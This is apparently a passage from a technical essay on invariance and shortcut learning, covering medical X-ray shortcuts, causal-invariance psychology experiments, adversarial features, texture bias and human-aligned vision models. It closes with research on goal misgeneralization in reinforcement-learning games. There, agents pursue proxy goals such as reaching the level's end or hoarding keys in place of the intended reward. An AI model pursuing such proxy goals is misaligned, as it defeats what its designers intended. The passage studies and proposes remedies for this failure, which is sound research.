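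In the X-ray task, models had to decide whether a picture showed any medical finding. The correlation between accuracy on the training source and accuracy on the new source was 0.86 over all the new source's pictures but −0.60 over the subset of 55,000, so the positive trend came from the remaining 23% of the pictures. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. In Terra Incognita, the subset included animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded pictures looked more like the training set, with a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight.

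A search through so many possible subsets will tend to find some with the pattern it selects for. Using separate test models guards against this, and the result held, though more weakly, when the search and the test used different families of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the examples that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, which suggests that the search had found something other than difficult pictures.

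A negative correlation doesn't prove that a shortcut caused it. Suppose some X-rays at the new hospital are mislabelled, or the hospital uses a different standard for what counts as a finding. A model that guesses will match half of those labels, while a model that has learned the training hospitals' standard perfectly will match none. Better models would then score worse because the labels changed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues' check on the hardest examples doesn't rule this out, because weak models get many of the mislabelled pictures "right", so those pictures need not be among the hardest. Separating the two explanations would require doctors to relabel the subset. The study does show that a high average correlation is compatible with large groups of cases where models that do better in the training environment do worse in the new one, so accuracy on the line is poor evidence that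 shortcuts are rare.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models on the image tasks without further training. On the selected subsets, the correlations were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers caution against reading this as robustness, because the models had not trained specifically on the home data. Either both sets were new to the models, or the models had already seen both, since many of these datasets are public.

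### Shortcuts that a new hospital reveals

Testing on data from a new source does sometimes expose a shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that learned to detect a metal token. The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions and tested networks on X-rays from institutions that had supplied none of the training data. A test at the same hospital would have hidden the problem, because the token looks the same in every X-ray taken there.

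The token is useful to a network because it shows where the picture was taken. Suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 2% at another. A network trained on both can lower its average error by recognizing the hospital and adjusting its estimate, without examining the lungs. At a third hospital, which places its tokens differently, this adjustment is useless or harmful.

Testing at a new hospital reveals this shortcut, but training with IRM on the first two hospitals would not necessarily remove it. The IRM condition compares average labels only for summaries that the environments share. If Φ keeps only the token, and the token identifies the hospital, the two hospitals share no summaries. A classifier that predicts 30% for one token and 2% for the other is then optimal for that Φ at both hospitals, so it counts as invariant. The alternative test, which compares the features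 given the label, would reject the token, but it also rejects some genuine causes.

Other shortcuts still work when the hospital changes. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to recognize a collapsed lung from pictures in which many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Hospitals in other cities use the tube too, so a model that looks for tubes could score well at every hospital in a benchmark and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones it is supposed to find. To expose this, someone would have to compare treated patients with untreated ones instead of comparing hospitals, and would probably think of doing so only after suspecting the tube.

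## What studies of people show about stable features and shared concepts

To judge whether a model uses the same features as people, and not a shortcut such as the chest tube, we need to know which features people use. Psychologists have studied how people judge causes and how much they agree about ordinary words. Computer scientists have compared the features that networks rely on with those that people can see.

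### What people expect to stay the same

The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Hongjing Lu argued in *Causal invariance as an essential constraint for creating a causal representation of the world* (2017) that people could not learn causes without assuming invariance. Nobody observes the influence of one cause by itself. A patient's headache might come from a medicine, from something else or from both, and the other causes differ from one clinic to the next. To work out what the medicine contributes, a person has to assume something about how it combines with the other causes. Cheng and Lu proposed that people assume by default that a cause works the same way whatever other causes are present, and that they revise their idea of what the cause is if the results contradict this.

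In *When Is a Cause the "Same"?*, Liljeholm and Cheng (2007) tested which quantity people expect to stay the same. They showed 50 students the results of two invented studies of allergy medicines, one patient at a time. For half the students, 16 of 24 patients in the first study had a headache before treatment and 22 had one after taking medicine A. In the second study, no patient had a headache before treatment and 18 of 24 had one after taking medicines A and B together. The students then had to say whether B causes headaches.

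Someone who compares the increases would say yes, because headaches rose by 6 patients in the first study and by 18 in the second. But in the first study only eight patients were free of headache to begin with, and six of them got one. That is 75%, the same share as 18 out of 24. Cheng calls this share the causal power of the treatment:

causal power = [P(headache | treatment) − P(headache | no treatment)] / [1 − P(headache | no treatment)]

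Of these 25 students, 18 said that B doesn't cause headaches, which is the right answer if A's causal power is constant. The other 25 students saw results in which the increase was six patients in both studies but the causal power differed. Only five of them said that B doesn't cause headaches.

A second experiment, with 30 students, involved one medicine and three studies. Half the students saw these results:

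| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headaches without the medicine | 16 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Headaches with the medicine | 22 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Causal power | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ten of the 15 said that the medicine had the same influence in every study. The other 15 saw the same three increases (6, 12 and 18 patients), but in their studies nobody had a headache without the medicine, so its causal power was 25%, 50% and 75%. Thirteen of these students concluded that the medicine was interacting with something else.

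IRM would treat the medicine in the table differently than the ten students did. It compares the average label across environments among cases with the same features. The share of treated patients with a headache falls from 92% to 83% to 75%, so the medicine fails the test, as the symptom did at the two clinics. People seem to expect invariance in how a cause operates, which can stay fixed while the probabilities that IRM checks all change.

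### Changing the concept to keep it stable

People also differ from IRM in what they do when invariance fails. *Causal invariance as a tacit aspiration* (Park, McGillivray and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who believes that fibre protects against high blood sugar. Whole fruit helps this person but juice with the same amount of fibre doesn't, so the effect of fibre isn't stable. The person can then look for a better description of the cause instead of giving up on fibre. Intact cell walls slow the release of sugar, and crushing the fruit breaks them. The person's new concept, "fibre in intact cells", predicts the results for both fruit and juice.

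Bye and Cheng (2022), in *Causal invariance guides inference of empirical integration rules*, tested a simple version of this with 254 adults, who played medical researchers investigating whether mineral supplements cause stomach aches. About half of them saw data in which no supplement caused stomach aches alone but certain pairs did. They then learned that a harmless pair, O and P, led to stomach aches when patients also took two new supplements, J and K. The question was whether J and K would cause stomach aches without O and P. Participants who had learned only that causes in this setting need a partner might expect the pair JK to need one too. But if they thought of each pair as a single cause that works the same way whatever else the patient takes, they would conclude that JK causes stomach aches by itself.

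Among participants who had clearly learned the rule about pairs, 14 of 18 blamed JK. When they then learned that JK causes stomach aches and J alone doesn't, only one of the 18 expected K to cause them alone. They therefore applied one rule within pairs and another between them, as Cheng's theory predicts. The rule was hard to learn, though, and the other 110 people in that condition failed at least one of the three checks. A larger group that passed only the most basic check gave similar answers. *Nodes from Arrows*, a 2026 talk, extends the same idea by proposing that when people find that causes interact, they redefine the cause so that invariance holds again.

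IRM can also construct new features, but only from the inputs it has. If nobody recorded whether the fruit was crushed, IRM can't find the stable description, while a person can go and look for it.

### Stable causes and unstable ones

People also judge causal claims by how stable they are. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, asked 182 adults to imagine being scientists on another planet. In one scenario, the scientists wanted to know whether eating yona plants gives sore antennas to lizard-like animals called zelmos. An experiment showed that eating yonas raised the rate of soreness by about 40 percentage points. A second experiment divided the zelmos by whether they drank salty or fresh water. In the stable version of the scenario, the increase was about 40 points in both groups. In the unstable version, it was about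 83 points with salty water and 1 point with fresh.

Participants then rated claims such as "For zelmos, eating yonas causes their antennas to become sore" from 1 to 7. They agreed less when the relation was unstable, even though the average effect was about the same. Stability accounted for 48% of the variation in ratings once other effects were set aside.

Vasilyeva and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 393 people, to test whether people penalize the unstable claim simply because it is false of half the zelmos. The kind of water that made yonas harmful was available to 30%, 50% or 70% of the animals. If this explanation were right, the penalty should shrink as more animals drink that water, but its size didn't change detectably.

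A third experiment used a realistic report about the vitamin folate and bone density. Some of the 201 participants read that folate worked equally well for people with either of two variants of a gene, and the rest read that it worked for people with only one of the variants. Those who read the stable version agreed more strongly that folate increases bone density, by about half a standard deviation. They were also more willing to consider taking it, by 0.42 standard deviations, but no more interested in a free brochure or in joining a trial.

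Vasilyeva and colleagues interpret the greater willingness as a preference for stability, because the average benefit was the same in both versions. But readers of the unstable version had an even chance of gaining nothing, so anyone who prefers a certain moderate benefit to a gamble on a larger one had a reason to be less interested, whatever they thought about stability. The researchers also excluded another 119 people who failed a memory check, so the results describe fairly attentive readers.

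Children may have to learn this preference, or learn when to apply it. *It Depends*, by Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues, reports that among 141 children aged four to seven, reliance on stability changed with age across several tasks.

These experiments are good evidence that adults value stability in a cause, but weaker evidence that they treat it as a sign of what is real. In *Humans' Invariance Assumption*, a commentary on Woodward's work, Cheng contrasts the pursuit of truth with the aim of causal learning, which she describes as knowledge that generalizes. How well knowledge generalizes is, on her account, a matter of degree and depends on what the reasoner needs. The experiments also gave participants ready-made categories. Nobody had to work out what a zelmo is by finding out which of its features are stable, though the argument about cows and grass depends on people forming concepts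 this way.

### How far people agree on ordinary words

A method can recover shared concepts only if people share them. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how widely people share concepts of ten common animals and ten American politicians. They gave each of 1,799 people one target, such as a finch, and asked which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. Each person judged all 36 pairs of the remaining nine animals or politicians, then judged them again. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did.

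People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't choosing at random. Marti and colleagues used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The model adds a group only if that makes the answers sufficiently easier to predict, given how often individuals contradict themselves. They found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

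Most people did not know about these differences. They tended to guess that about two thirds of others would agree with them, whatever the real level of agreement. Their guesses rose only for questions on which at least 80% of others did agree. Someone who designs training data may therefore be wrongly confident that everyone sorts things as they do.

The paper's figure for average agreement between different people, 50% with a range from 33% to 62%, is hard to interpret. The paper says it means that two people are as likely to disagree as agree. But on a question with two possible answers, average agreement in a large group can hardly fall below 50%, because even an evenly split group reaches about that level. The 33% figure must therefore measure something else, perhaps agreement beyond chance. The groups are better evidence of variety than this average.

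The study also measured only part of what it takes to share a concept. Asked whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, someone thinking of ancestry will choose the chicken, while someone thinking of where penguins live may choose the whale. Both would still label the same photographs "penguin". People can therefore agree on labels and disagree on similarity, and training a classifier on labels requires only that they agree on the labels.

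A second experiment by Marti and colleagues suggests where people's concepts differ. They asked 1,000 people whether each of 105 adjectives applied to particular animals or politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. In this example, people mostly agreed about features that anyone can check by looking.

People also sometimes disagree about what belongs in a category. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Verheyen and Storms, 2013) reanalysed judgments about membership in eight everyday categories. For most of the categories, the participants fell into subgroups that used different criteria, rather than differing only in how strict they were. The criteria were closely related, so the subgroups would give the same answer in most cases. Marti and colleagues cite a study by the linguist William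 Labov, who found that people disagree more about objects on the border between cups and bowls than about typical cups. Similar results hold for other concepts. So a method for finding shared concepts is most likely to work on typical cases, where ordinary training also works best.

### Agreement between languages

Languages provide another test, because their speakers live in the same physical world and could divide it up differently. The best-studied example is colour. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 unwritten languages, about 25 for each, named 330 coloured chips. Paul Kay and Terry Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, found that the centres of the colour categories lie much closer together across languages than chance would produce.

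The number of categories and their boundaries vary much more. In *Color categories are not universal*, Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff (2000) studied the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, whose language has five basic colour terms, including *nol*, which covers both green and blue. English speakers remembered colours better when the options they chose between were on opposite sides of the boundary between green and blue. Berinmo speakers did better when the options were on opposite sides of the boundary between *nol* and *wor*, a term that covers yellow, orange and brown. Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown (2009) found in the survey's data that a few patterns of naming recur around the world, and that speakers of the same language often follow different patterns.

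A colour chip reflects light in the same way wherever it is, so reflectance, the physical property behind colour words, is highly invariant. This invariance across places can identify reflectance as the property to track without determining where green ends and blue begins, so people may still disagree about the boundary.

People can name artefacts differently even when they see them in much the same way. In *Knowing versus naming*, Barbara Malt and colleagues (1999) showed 60 household containers to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. English speakers used seven names for them, Spanish speakers 15 and Chinese speakers five, and the categories often cut across one another. But the three groups largely agreed on which containers were similar. This is the reverse of the penguin case, where people agree on the name and may disagree on the similarities. Anyone measuring shared concepts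 therefore has to decide whether to count agreement on names or on similarities.

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (2020), Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They used text to find which words have similar meanings within each language, then checked whether the translations of those words were also similar in meaning in the other languages. Words for numbers, quantities and family relations matched best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well. Meanings matched better between languages whose speakers had similar cultures.

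The result for natural kinds is surprising if human concepts of them are based on their stable properties. But a word's neighbours in text reflect what people say about a thing as well as which things they apply the word to. The word for "cow" may appear near the word for "temple" in one language and near the word for "hamburger" in another, even though speakers of both would pick out the same animals. Studies of which animals people distinguish can find close agreement. The biologist Ernst Mayr reported that people in the mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 bird species he recognized there.

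Agreement therefore seems strongest for things that fall into distinct groups in nature, as most species living in one place do, and for systems with a fixed internal order, such as numbers. It is weaker for boundaries on a continuous scale, names of artefacts, borderline members, and similarity judgments that depend on what a person finds important. This pattern fits the natural abstraction hypothesis better in some areas than in others, and a method that works for birds may have no single right answer to find for cups or colours.

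### Predictive features that people don't notice

Even for categories that people share, a network can use features that people don't use. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a network changes its answer. They proposed that the alterations change real features of the picture, which networks use because those features predict the label. Many researchers had previously thought of such errors as a malfunction.

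Let a feature be a function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an opponent changes each picture in the worst way within a set Δ of small changes:

E[min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition.

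An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each varying randomly in brightness with a standard deviation of 1. In pictures of cows, half of the pixels, scattered in a fixed pattern, are brighter by 0.02 on average and the rest are darker by 0.02. Pictures of camels have the reverse pattern. Nobody could see the difference. But if a network adds the bright half and subtracts the dark half, the total averages +200 for cows and −200 for camels, with a standard deviation of only 100. The sign of the total therefore gives the right animal 97.7% of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.04 against the pattern moves the average total for cows from +200 to −200.

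To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

1. Take a picture, such as one of a dog, and choose a different class, such as cat.
2. Make small changes to the picture until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Add the altered picture to the new training set with the label "cat".

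They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures. In one version, they chose the new class at random, so the visible object carried almost no information about the label. In the other, they replaced each class with the next one on the list, so a network that relied on the visible object would get the test pictures wrong. They used CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

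| Training set | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The new networks had therefore learned something true about cats from pictures in which people see no cats.

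They also made the opposite kind of dataset by generating pictures that kept only the features used by a network trained to resist small alterations. An ordinary network trained on those pictures scored about 85% on CIFAR-10's normal test. It also gave the right answer on about half of the maliciously altered pictures, whereas a network trained on the original data got nearly all of them wrong.

These results count against the claim that predictive features are the ones people share. Non-robust features work on new pictures, so they aren't accidents of a few training pictures. They may well come from the animal itself, as a cow's hide does. If so, requiring invariance across countries need not remove them.

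The experiment is weaker evidence about stability. The test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so it shows that the features predict well under familiar conditions, but not whether they would still do so with a different camera or in another country. Later work also narrows the claim. Preetum Nakkiran (2019) made alterations that fool a network but teach a new network nothing useful, so some errors of this kind are bugs. Ang Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that robust features remained useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture, but non-robust features were of little use to them. If so, requiring features to be useful across several kinds of training could exclude many non-robust ones.

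These alterations also affect people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. The effect is small, whereas the same kind of alteration can reverse a network's answer.

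### Small changes as environments

A defender of invariance has a natural reply. If a slight change to the pixels reverses what a feature indicates, the feature isn't invariant, and the fault lies with a list of environments that left such changes out. One can add them by training on the worst small change to each picture:

minimize E[max over δ in Δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

This is adversarial training, and it makes networks rely less on non-robust features. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from about 95% to 91% and raised accuracy on altered ones from under 5% to over 80%.

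But researchers have to choose Δ, and they usually allow any change below a certain size because people don't notice such changes and would give the altered picture the same label. A creature with sharper eyes might see the scattered pattern in the cow pictures as plainly as people see an outline. It would think that reversing the pattern turned the cow into something else, and would leave that change out of Δ. Ilyas and colleagues accept this point, and describe vulnerability to these alterations as a human-centred phenomenon. When researchers add imperceptible changes to the environments, the method recovers features closer to human ones partly because human perception determined which changes to add.

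Ordinary noise is a weak way to justify Δ without mentioning people. Dust, cheap lenses and electronic noise all change pixels slightly, but these changes rarely line up with the pattern a network uses. In the invented example, random shifts of 0.04 in each pixel would change the total by about 4, compared with 400 for a deliberate change. Natural disturbances would therefore leave the feature almost as useful as before, and only an opponent who knew about the feature would give a learner a strong reason to drop it.

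### Pictures that only a network recognizes

Adversarial alterations show that a network can respond to changes that people ignore. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for changes that people notice but networks don't respond to. Metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response in a system. To make one for a network, the researchers recorded a chosen layer's response to a natural picture, then adjusted random noise until it produced a matching response in that layer. They did the same with recordings of speech.

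People then tried to name the object from 16 categories or recognize the spoken word. If a network ignored only what people ignore, people would have recognized its metamers easily. They did recognize metamers from the early layers easily, but those from the late layers of most networks looked or sounded like noise to them, even though the network still classified these metamers as the original object or word.

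Other networks often failed to recognize these metamers too. Many of the invariances were therefore specific to one network, and not shared with people or with other networks that had learned the task. This counts against the hope that different systems trained on similar data will learn the same features. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier for people to recognize, though still harder than natural pictures. Neither larger datasets nor training to reduce reliance on texture removed the problem in the models that Feather and colleagues tested, which are now several years old.

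A network can thus meet a requirement for invariance and still be invariant to far too much. The theorems on separating content from style rule this out by requiring the representation to keep all the information about the content. But a classifier has to keep only enough information to choose between the labels it was given.

### Texture and shape

The most familiar difference between people and networks is that networks rely more on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Across their experiments, 97 people took part. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, the figure was 22%. It rose to 81% after the researchers retrained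 the network on pictures with textures taken from random paintings, and the retrained network also coped better with several kinds of distorted picture.

The retraining made texture unreliable and left shape intact, so it is an example of choosing environments to match human preferences. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) found that ordinary training choices also change how much networks rely on texture or shape. Cropping pictures at random made networks rely more on texture, because a small crop usually preserves an animal's hide and cuts off its outline. Distorting the colours and blurring the pictures made them rely more on shape.

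The gap has since narrowed without any special training against texture. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported that a vision model with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87% of the time. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) reported 99% for Imagen, a model that generates pictures from text, when they used it as a classifier. Gavrikov and colleagues (2024) found that models combining vision with language can change their preference when a user's question emphasizes shape or texture. There is also some doubt that the older networks relied mainly on texture in the first place. Burgert and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other, and concluded that those networks rely mainly on local shape features.

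A model that chooses by shape as often as people do may not perceive shape as they do, and it may differ from them in other ways even when its answers are similar. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, a 2025 paper, compared the properties that explain similarity judgments in people and in a network. Visual properties dominated in the network, whereas people relied more on what things are and what they are for.

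### Training on human similarity judgments

If human concepts track what is stable, making a network more human-like should help it in new conditions. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They began with a large set of human choices about which of three pictures is the odd one out. Such choices reveal how people group things at several levels, from breeds of dog to the difference between animals and vehicles. According to *When AI "thinks" like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, vision models generally fail to capture these levels and have trouble relating things that belong together but look different.

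Their method, AligNet, has three steps:

1. Adjust the representation of a pretrained model so that it predicts the human choices. This model becomes the teacher.
2. Use the teacher to choose the odd one out in a much larger collection of pictures, for which no human judgments exist.
3. Train other vision models to reproduce the teacher's choices.

The resulting models matched human judgments better. Google DeepMind (2025), where several of the researchers work, reports that they were also more robust and generalized better. The robustness tests included new subtypes of the classes seen in training, such as new breeds of dog, and photographs chosen because earlier networks got them wrong.

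Earlier results suggest that the benefit depends on how a model is fitted to human judgments. In 2023, Muttenthaler and several of the same colleagues found that fitting a model without further constraints damaged finer distinctions it had already learned, so they had to preserve those deliberately. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relation, in which the models most similar to people and those least similar both learned better from a few examples and withstood changes in the data better than the models in between. Human-like representations are therefore one of several ways a model can be robust.

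The AligNet result supports the idea that human concepts are useful in new conditions, which is the reverse of the claim that a search for stable features will find human concepts. The tests also partly favor this result by design. When a model has to recognize a new breed as a dog, the right answer is "dog" because people group the breeds together, so a model that has learned human groupings has an advantage whether or not they reflect anything stable in nature. A cleaner test would use labels that don't come from human judgment, such as whether a plant is poisonous or a patient survived. It would measure whether training on human similarity judgments still helps when the plants or patients come from somewhere new.

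## Experiments on goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning

In a video game, the rules determine which outcomes earn reward, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgment. A system's goal is also easier to observe in a game than with pictures, because when two possible goals lie in different places, researchers can watch which way the agent goes.

### The coin and the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates as many levels as a researcher wants, with different layouts and obstacles.

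Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained on 100,000 of these levels, usually ran past a moved coin but sometimes picked it up only because it lay in their path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this can happen. On levels with moved coins, their trained agent got the coin 59.1% of the time, while a program that made random rightward moves got it 55.5% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and pits. A success rate above half is therefore no evidence that an agent has learned to seek the coin.

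Langosco and colleagues next trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a growing share of the levels. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the training coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then succeeded wherever the coin was placed. Both teams used ordinary training, without an objective that favours invariance.

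It is less clear what the agents were pursuing instead of the coin. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images with and without a coin. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let agents pass through the wall at the end. Agents reached this wall 114 times and kept going every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, so a single reward produced two proxy goals.

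### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other games. In the first, a mouse searched mazes for cheese that always lay in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, making the region larger for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variation an agent needs therefore differs between games.

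The second game had no favoured location. The mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour instead of shape. Colour and shape always appeared together in training, so either choice is consistent with the training data, and choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer meant "line".

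In the third game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys the agent held.

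### Levels that never separate two goals

A short calculation shows why comparing the original CoinRun levels would not have helped. Let C be 1 when the agent touches the coin and W be 1 when it reaches the right-hand end, and scale the reward R so that the coin is worth 1. In every original level C and W are equal, so

E[R | C = 1] = E[R | W = 1] = 1

A representation that keeps only W and one that keeps only C both pass the test used in invariant risk minimization (IRM) with zero error. The 100,000 levels are far more environments than most of the theorems require, but although the monsters and platforms vary between levels, the distance between the coin and the end never does. If the candidate causes were C and W, invariant causal prediction (ICP) would accept either one alone, and would therefore report neither. This result is more useful than a wrong answer because it shows the designer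 that the levels are consistent with more than one goal.

If we add a second environment in which 2% of the levels have a coin elsewhere, and the agent runs past it, the average reward for reaching the end falls to 0.98 there, while the reward for touching the coin stays at 1. A representation that keeps only W then fails the test, but one that keeps both C and W still passes. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors might reduce goal misgeneralization, but they have in mind training environments that are already diverse.

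### Invariant methods for agents

Two methods from 2020 apply invariance to reinforcement learning agents. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) consider environments that share the same hidden states, rules and rewards but look different to the agent. For example, a robot washing dishes may work in kitchens with different wallpaper. They assume that each observation determines the hidden state behind it, that variables affect one another only from one moment to the next, and that each environment results from an intervention on a single variable.

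Under these assumptions, they prove that an agent can discard everything except the variables that determine the reward and the direct and indirect causes of those variables. The earlier causes matter because an agent also needs to predict future rewards. In a game where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but their speeds determine what happens next.

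The method finds these variables by running ICP with the reward as the target, then with each cause it finds as the target, until no new causes appear. This requires named variables and linear relations. For images, Zhang and colleagues train a network to predict rewards and future states. They also train a classifier to guess the environment from the network's representation, and train the network to make that guess as hard as possible.

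They tested this version on a simulated running animal, using two background colours in training and others in the test. It predicted the animal's movements better than IRM, which was hard to tune, and better than a model trained on the pooled data. In the pole game, they gave the agent a noisy version of the true state and a clean copy multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. The copy was easier to use but misleading in the test, where they multiplied it by 3. Their agent lost much less performance than agents trained with IRM or on pooled data.

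Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, apply the IRM objective to actions. A policy π is a rule that chooses an action from what the representation Φ keeps. If Rᵈ is the average total reward in domain d, their objective is:

maximize Σ_d Rᵈ(π∘Φ) over Φ and π, such that π maximizes Rᵈ(π̄∘Φ) over all policies π̄, for every training domain d

In practice, each domain has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. Training updates the policies in turn, each to improve how the average performs in that policy's domain. In one experiment, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys and was then tested with grey ones. Its average reward was 0.85, compared with 0.80 for an agent trained in the ordinary way, and its reward varied less between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.03, compared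 with 0.12).

In another experiment, a robot arm with a hook learned to open doors with little or no friction in their hinges. On much stiffer doors it succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 78% for an arm trained the ordinary way, though results varied widely between runs. In all five runs it learned to hook the handle, while ordinary training usually produced an arm that pushed with the outside of the hook, which works less reliably on stiff doors.

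These experiments test whether an agent stays competent when irrelevant details change. An agent confused by a grey key has lost a skill, and none of the tests offers a second goal that it could pursue competently. Applying either method to CoinRun would also require suitable environments. Sonar and colleagues require domains that differ without changing the best actions. A designer could create these by extending some levels beyond the coin, but would think to do so only if they already knew that the end of the level was irrelevant.

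In the game with keys and chests, collecting a key is a real cause of reward, because an agent cannot open a chest without one. Zhang and colleagues' theorem therefore implies, correctly, that the agent should keep track of keys. But nothing in the theorem rules out valuing keys for their own sake, so a feature can be stable, causal and familiar to people and still be the wrong goal.

### Searching for the levels that matter

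Instead of looking for what stays the same, a training method can look for levels in which the agent does badly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use a quantity called regret. If V(π; θ) is the average reward of policy π in level θ, its regret is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

which is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that level.

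They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for a proxy goal is also best for the true goal, and C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal loses more than C of the true reward. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, while most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and training stops at some policy within ε of the best average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, this policy may pursue the proxy goal everywhere. A policy that does so loses no reward in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing, an agent that always heads for the corner can be within 0.01 of the best average.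 That agent may lose more than half of the available reward if every level it meets later is 0.5-distinguishing.

Minimax regret training instead minimizes the policy's maximum regret across levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in all of them and has zero regret. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of this minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level. Its reward is also within ε of the best possible on any later mixture of these levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training.

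Real training only approximates this. In the experiments, an automatic adversary kept a store of levels where the agent's regret seemed high, and the agent trained on them repeatedly. A more advanced adversary also edited stored levels to make similar ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. These are the shares at which ordinary training began to produce the intended behaviour:

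| Game | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | collect keys | about 10% |

In the first game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. The best results came from the adversary that edited levels, when it could calculate each level's highest possible score exactly. It was then highly robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

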